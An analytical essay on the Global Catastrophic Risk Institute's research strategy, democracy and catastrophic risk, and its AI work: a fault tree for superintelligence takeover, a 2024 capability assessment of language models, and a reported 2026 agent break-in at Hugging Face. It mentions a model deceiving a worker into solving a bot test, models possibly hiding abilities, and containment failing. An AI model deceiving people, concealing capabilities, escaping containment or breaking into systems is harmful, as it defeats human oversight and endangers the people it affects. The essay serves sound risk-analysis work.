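GCRI has worked with many people outside the small community that studies existential risk. For a 2024 report, it surveyed 168 virologists, infectious disease epidemiologists and other scientists on whether COVID-19 came from wild animals or from scientific research, and on what the answer implies for future pandemics. Baum and Andreas Vilhelmsson wrote about nuclear winter in a public health journal in 2023. For the August 2026 report on militaries, Baum worked with co-authors who have extensive experience in military affairs and international security. The report covers the ways armed forces affect catastrophic risk besides fighting wars, including their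 technology research, their environmental damage and their part in managing disasters.

The institute also tries to bring people into the field. In 2024 it advised 23 people, made 16 introductions and had three fellows, one of whom was working on connections with the insurance industry.

These are all outputs, and the 2024 annual report does not name a decision that GCRI's work changed. The most famous success in Baum and Barrett's account, the one involving Gorbachev, came from other researchers. Grants show that funders thought GCRI's work worth paying for, which is weaker evidence of its effect than a policy it changed.

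Nobody could observe a fall in the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1.9%, so it would be unfair to ask GCRI to prove one. But the steps between research and lower risk are easier to observe. An official can say which study changed a decision, as Gorbachev did, and an outsider can check whether a new policy uses an institute's analysis. Without such evidence, GCRI's account of how research reduces risk is plausible but largely untested on its own work.

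### From advising officials to organizing citizens

In 2017, Baum and Barrett worried that officials might ignore expert advice. Baum now worries that such advice can harm democracy even when officials take it. In a July 2026 statement on his website, he writes that he and his colleagues have mostly given politically neutral input directly to government officials. He says this "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" and leaves nobody with the power to push back when officials go wrong.

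Baum thinks the United States faces two fundamental threats: extreme catastrophe and a change of political regime, such as the loss of democracy. He believes that the 2024 election and the Trump administration have increased both. But he traces much of the trouble to the 1970s, when he says American political culture began to grow more individualistic, more tolerant of inequality and corruption, and less interested in civic life or government solutions. He thinks this has weakened democracy and made catastrophic risks harder to address. He therefore wants experts to help citizens organize to elect better politicians and press them for better policies. Technical knowledge can still inform what the citizens fight for.

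Baum has developed the case in a recent series of articles, the *GCRI Series on Democracy and Global Catastrophic Risk*. He describes them as covering the decline of public participation and his "own uncomfortable role" in it, political corruption, how governments make decisions, and how policy campaigns have fared with and without significant citizen involvement. One article proposes "democratic welfarism" as the successor to neoliberalism.

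In his statement, Baum cites historical examples as evidence. In the 1980s, Americans campaigned for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union, and he says their campaign helped end the Cold War and may have prevented a large nuclear war. In the 2010s, climate advocates fell short with a narrow insider strategy and succeeded after they engaged the grassroots. He also cites recent public opposition to data centers. His example of harmful advocacy is opposition to nuclear power, which he attributes to misperceptions about the risks of different energy sources.

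GCRI has used the Cold War to support two different theories. Baum and Barrett credited research that reached Gorbachev directly, while the 2026 statement credits citizens who organized. Both may have contributed, but Gorbachev did not answer to American voters, and the outcome alone can't show which mattered more. The climate example has a similar weakness, because other things, including the price of clean energy, changed between the failure and the success.

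In the nuclear power example, opposition grew even though experts who could have corrected the misperceptions were available throughout, so expert knowledge does not reliably steer a movement. It is also unclear whether the opposition did harm overall. Nuclear power is on GCRI's own list of risk-risk tradeoffs, and GCRI hasn't finished the kind of assessment that would show whether the campaigners raised or lowered the total risk.

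### Does democracy reduce the risk?

Baum's program assumes that stronger democracy generally helps. *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, by the philosophers Porter and Gibbons (2024), gives three reasons to doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk. First, learning about politics takes effort and one vote changes almost nothing, so most voters stay ignorant. Second, for similar reasons, voters have little incentive to reason well, and they may lose friends by moderating their views. Third, politicians who want to be re-elected favor visible benefits now over protection later.

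A common reply is that crowds can be wise even when their members are not, but under Condorcet's jury theorem this depends on how likely each member is to be right. If 101 people vote independently, the majority will choose the better option about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of choosing it, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Porter and Gibbons think voters probably fall below 50% on many important issues, including existential risk. By this reasoning, organizing could make matters worse, because people who get their views from the same campaign are no longer independent.

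Their conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because they say nobody knows which political system would do best, and they don't claim to know that democracy does worse than the alternatives. They also argue against the view that justice requires equal voting rights, whereas Baum wants more participation within an existing democracy. Their point that special interests often capture elected officials even supports him, since an organized public is an obvious way to counter those interests.

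There is little evidence from actual societies. *Participation, inclusion, democracy, and resilience* describes research by Peregrine, who links wider political participation in past societies to a better response to volcanic winters. Peregrine thinks participation made those societies more flexible. The research is about coping with disasters rather than preventing them, and past societies may be a poor guide to modern states. On climate policy, Mittiga (2025) writes that no empirical evidence establishes that either the liberal Western approach or a fully authoritarian one is superior.

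One alternative is to remove long-term policy from voters' control, for instance by giving expert panels a veto over elected officials. Gregory and Maheshwari argue that this is incompatible with democracy. Baum would presumably agree, since it is a more extreme version of the practice he regrets.

His own 2015 paper suggests that organizing could work where a cause appeals to people's present concerns. If people barely value lives saved a century from now, a movement built on the far future will stay small. A movement against nuclear war can appeal to people's fear for their own families, and one for clean energy can promise lower bills. Organizing would do much less for refuges and other measures that offer little to people alive today. The 2015 advice therefore matters more for organizing than for advising a single official, because a movement needs motives that very many people share,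 not just one person's.

It also makes nonpartisanship harder to maintain. Baum calls the Trump administration "a major problem" and wants citizens to elect better politicians. He had already considered partisan action in 2017, when he and Barrett observed that winning votes for Democrats on other issues could reduce climate risk, though they added that whether to support a party also depends on its record on the other risks. US law bars tax-exempt charities from campaigning for candidates, so they could carry out only part of what Baum proposes.

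People can organize around an issue without joining a party. The arms control campaigns of the 1980s pressed a Republican president, Ronald Reagan, who later signed a major treaty with Gorbachev. An expert who joins such a campaign can still give both parties the same estimate of the risk. But officials who oppose the campaign will have a new reason to distrust that estimate. Baum and Barrett had already named hostility to experts among the reasons the direct approach fails.

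## How the approach shaped GCRI's work on AI

GCRI has had more money to try out its approach on AI than on any other subject. Barrett and Baum began with standard risk analysis tools, and Baum has since turned to the politics of AI companies and of the towns where they build data centers.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. They put the unwanted event at the top and, below it, the conditions that would have to hold for it to happen. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree for a takeover catastrophe, in which a superintelligence takes control of the world and causes extreme harm, possibly human extinction. A superintelligence is an AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

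GCRI researchers modeled one route to a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, and each improved version improves itself again until it becomes superintelligent, a process called takeoff. For a catastrophe to follow, the AI must gain control and use that control to cause harm on a catastrophic scale. Three conditions must hold for each of these two steps.

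| The AI gains control of the world | The AI uses its control catastrophically |
|---|---|
| Takeoff to superintelligence is possible | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| People create a seed AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters the AI |

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of them highly uncertain. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the six conditions has a probability of 0.5, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 to the sixth power, or about 1.6%. At 0.8 each, it is about 26%. Two people who differ moderately on each condition can therefore differ by a factor of about seventeen on the chance of catastrophe.

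The tree helps researchers see where they disagree. Nick Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence that already had the power to dominate the world. Anyone who agrees would set the probability of the last condition to 1, which raises the estimate from 1.6% to 3.1%. Some researchers think a sufficiently intelligent AI would become cooperative on its own. But Steve Omohundro thinks almost any simple goal could be dangerous, because even an AI built to play chess might hoard the world's resources to play better.

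Each condition's probability is estimated "given that the earlier ones hold" because the conditions may be related. A careless company might neglect both containment and safe goals, so the two failures would tend to occur together. Estimating each probability separately and multiplying the results would then understate the risk.

Lower in the tree, a single fault is often enough to cause a failure. An attempt to make the AI's goals safe can fail because the theory is wrong, the code has an error, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. If each of these four faults has an independent 20% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 59%.

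Barrett and Baum were least sure how the safety measures combine. Developers might give the seed AI safe goals, keep its goals stable as it improves, leave it open to training during takeoff, or do something else. Any one of these might be enough, or all four might be necessary. Suppose each has an independent 30% chance of failing. The whole attempt then fails less than 1% of the time if one success is enough, but 76% of the time if all four must succeed. Finding out how many must succeed would be much more useful than a better estimate of the 30%.

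The model also includes five interventions: review boards for risky projects, more safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. Each affects particular parts of the tree. For example, a review board could stop a seed AI project or require containment, while enhanced humans would help mainly in a slow takeoff. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute notes in its summary that researchers could estimate how well each intervention works if they had probabilities for the parts. Barrett and Baum left these estimates to future work, so the tree can't yet be used to get numbers for the knapsack.

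Baum and Barrett later wrote that much of the model's value comes from laying out assumptions and seeing how they relate to the risk, which is a fair description of its strengths. Even with good numbers, it would cover only part of the risk from AI, because it leaves out catastrophes that do not begin with a self-improving machine.

### Whether to launch

A superintelligence with safe goals might prevent nuclear wars and pandemics, so the decision to launch one depends partly on how dangerous it would be to go without it. *The Great Downside Dilemma for Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) compares such decisions to choosing whether to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was broke and seriously ill might accept. The paper's first historical example is the nuclear test of 1945. Some of the physicists worried that the explosion could ignite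 the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but they thought the chance was exceptionally small, and the test went ahead.

A developer who studies only AI cannot tell whether launching a superintelligence would raise or lower the total risk of global catastrophe, because that depends on the other risks. In a made-up example, the other risks have a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century. Launching a superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing one, but if the launch goes well, the other risks fall to 5%. The total with a launch is then 14.5%, so launching looks safer. If the other risks were only 10% without a launch, launching would look more dangerous.

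But the developer could also delay the launch. Suppose waiting ten years carries a 2% chance of some other catastrophe but lets safety researchers halve the risk of the launch. The total risk falls to about 11.6%, which is lower than the risk of launching immediately. The case for waiting weakens if a less careful rival would launch in the meantime.

Like GCRI's cost-effectiveness formula, the comparison treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Accepting a 10% chance of extinction to avoid a 20% chance of a disaster that people would recover from could be a terrible choice.

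It is also unclear how a safe superintelligence would reduce the other risks. If it could only give advice, governments might ignore it, as they often ignore human experts. If it could overrule them, humanity would have lost control of its own future. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that this loss is not itself a catastrophe, but they say this is contestable and do not endorse it. Baum and Barrett mention a third possibility, in which people keep the superintelligence contained and use it themselves. The outcome would then depend on who those people were and what they wanted.

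### Working through concerns people already have

Baum and Barrett described superintelligence as a fringe topic in policy circles in 2017 and proposed to raise it through discussions of unemployment, which was already a top priority. The two are connected because a superintelligence might be able to do nearly any job. The proposal makes sense as a way to get attention, but the usual remedies for unemployment, such as retraining, would not change any of the six conditions in the fault tree.

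Baum also wanted to end a quarrel between AI experts who cared mainly about existing and near-future AI and those who cared mainly about superintelligence. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) argued that some actions available now would address both concerns. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a different division, between "intellectualists," who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting, and "societalists," who develop it to benefit society. Baum sided with the societalists and wanted to strengthen social norms in their favor. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh later called the split between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake, and cited Baum's paper.

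One objection is that near-term measures may do little about extreme risks. A rule against biased hiring software, for example, does not contain a superintelligence or give it safe goals. A grant reviewer had a related doubt about Baum's far future paper, which he thought rested on a few "relatively tenuous" examples. Baum replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the central ideas of both that paper and the 2018 one had held up well. He pointed to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's article and to a study of near-term risks from malicious uses of AI, led by two institutes known for studying extreme risks. He said he did not know how much GCRI had influenced this work.

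That reply shows that other researchers liked the idea, but not that near-term measures reduce extreme risk. Baum gave a better answer in 2024, when he argued that strong institutions for governing AI would help with the full range of problems. One way to check such claims is to ask whether a measure changes any of the six conditions in the fault tree. The hiring rule changes none of them, but an agency with the power to halt a dangerous project could change several.

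Companies are an obvious place to apply such measures. In a 2021 paper, Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Baum discuss nine types of actors, inside and outside a company, who can steer its AI work toward the public interest. Baum says they can do so even when the public interest conflicts with profit. According to GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the institute's AI work draws on insights from climate change, nuclear weapons and other fields. In his forum posts, Baum cites genetic engineering as a field where safety rules succeeded, and says the key was that the scientists themselves accepted them.

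Corporate governance cannot reach every AI developer, however. A 2020 GCRI survey identified 72 projects across 37 countries to develop AI with general abilities. One cluster was corporate projects already active on safety. Most of the academic projects and small private companies were not, and pressure on large companies would do little to change them.

### How language models measured up in 2024

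The fault tree described a machine that nobody had built. After ChatGPT appeared, people began to worry about takeover by large language models, the systems that produce text in reply to users. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, compared what published research showed about those models with seven characteristics an AI might need. He took the first six from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and summarized the risk in a simplified formula:

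$$R = P_T(C_1, \dots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

*P<sub>T</sub>* is the probability that the AI can take over, which depends on six capabilities. *P<sub>K</sub>* is the probability that a takeover catastrophe follows if the AI can take over, which depends on its goals. These are the same two branches as in the fault tree, but Baum now also considered a gradual takeover, in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI until they can't take it back.

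| Characteristic | What the AI would do | What Baum found in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increase its own abilities | Models could improve in a few subjects by training on their own answers, but industrial research drove progress |
| Strategizing | Plan toward distant goals against intelligent opposition | Models failed basic planning tasks |
| Social manipulation | Get people to help it, knowingly or not | Models could deceive, but often made things up or missed the point |
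| Hacking | Exploit security flaws to pursue its goals | Models were useful to human attackers |
| Technology research | Invent technologies to thwart people | Models were tools for human scientists |
| Economic productivity | Earn resources or make workers unnecessary | Models helped workers but were too unreliable to run an economy |
| Dangerous goals | Pursue aims that lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unresolved |

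The evidence ranged from controlled experiments to anecdotes. In one test of planning, researchers asked GPT-4, then a leading model, for sentences that would still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. In reverse, one of its attempts read "Survive to both need we." But a model reportedly claimed to be a person with poor eyesight and persuaded a worker to solve an online test meant to keep out bots.

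The models were bad at strategizing, which Baum considered arguably the most important capability, so he thought the probability that they could take over was low, perhaps very low. He did not rule it out, because the models might have undiscovered abilities or be hiding some, and because nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires. He thought future models would probably run into fundamental limits of deep learning, the technique behind them, but noted that experts disagreed and that existing models had already surprised people.

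Baum now writes on his website that the models fell short on all seven characteristics, but the paper is less definite about goals. A model built to choose the best next piece of text could, in theory, seize the world's computers to choose better, and that goal doesn't require keeping people alive. Or the model might have no concept of the world outside its text, in which case it probably couldn't take over.

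He mainly advised monitoring AI systems for increases in these characteristics and preparing stricter measures, such as halting research until the danger had been resolved. He thought more extreme steps were premature. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a worldwide moratorium on more powerful models, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centers. Baum pointed out that this could increase the risk of nuclear war, a risk-risk tradeoff that is the reverse of the launch dilemma. He didn't say how large an increase in the seven characteristics would justify stricter measures, which makes it easy to explain away a warning sign.

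In April 2025 Baum was still skeptical. His website attributes this to the "bags of heuristics" theory that language models rely on many narrow rules of thumb and lack a general understanding of the world. If the theory is right, they should fail at difficult and unfamiliar problems.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills.

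The break-in is most relevant to hacking. In every example Baum reviewed in 2024, people used a model as a tool, but here the agents carried out the attack themselves. The break-in may also be relevant to strategizing, since getting past a real company's defenses usually takes several steps, but it does not by itself show how far ahead the agents planned. It is even weaker evidence of dangerous goals, because an AI can break into a computer system for a narrow purpose without seeking control of anything larger.

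The break-in does not refute the "bags of heuristics" theory. Many attacks reuse known techniques, which a large enough collection of rules of thumb might cover. A defender of the theory could also say that enough of these rules, combined in the right way, add up to real reasoning. That may be true, but then the theory gives little reason to expect the models to stop improving.

We learn little from the break-in about social manipulation, technology research or economic productivity, and it doesn't settle the question of intelligence amplification. Baum wrote in 2024 that he would be much more concerned if existing models did most of the cutting-edge research on new ones, and evidence of that has to come largely from inside the AI companies.

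Baum's 2024 finding on hacking is therefore out of date. His low estimate of the risk rested more on the models' poor planning than on their hacking ability, and a successful break-in is a good reason to test their planning again. An attack on one company is still far from control of the world. But Baum had asked for monitoring to catch changes like this, so by his own standard the break-in was a warning sign.

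Monitoring also depends on companies reporting what happens. The European Union's AI Act requires them to report some incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes important limits to that duty. It argues for interpreting the rules in light of their purpose, so that incidents like the one at Hugging Face do not go unreported. It cites two more incidents from 2026 as examples of this risk, including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

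### Baum's strategy and the opposition to data centers

Baum published two articles on AI during the year. He says the first, *AI risk and strategy, early 2026*, published in April, records mixed progress and presents a strategy that accounts for difficult political realities in the United States. *Reflections on mid-2026 AI-cyber risk and governance*, published in July, discusses recent cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response. In his summary of this work, Baum still considers an imminent AI takeover unlikely, though with "some worrying uncertainty."

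His view of the politics has changed more than his view of the risk. In a forum post around the end of 2019, he wrote that AI "still flies under the radar" in American politics, and that this gave expert insiders like him more opportunity to have an impact. By July 2026 he was praising ordinary citizens for opposing data centers. He said it was good that their opposition was changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models.

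He was right that policy was changing. That same month, New York moved to pause data center permits for a year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Someone can oppose a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without thinking about superintelligence. In a 2015 paper, Baum recommended appealing to such present concerns. It is less clear that the opposition reduces the risk of a takeover. Fewer data centers could slow the development of more powerful models, which would give researchers more time to make them safe. But Barrett and Baum pointed out in 2017 that a seed AI built later would have better hardware, so it might take off faster and thus be harder to contain. Limits on data centers would partly offset this by restricting the hardware, but only if companies couldn't build elsewhere.

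Companies could also address both complaints directly, by running their data centers quietly and paying for the power themselves, without making the models inside any safer.
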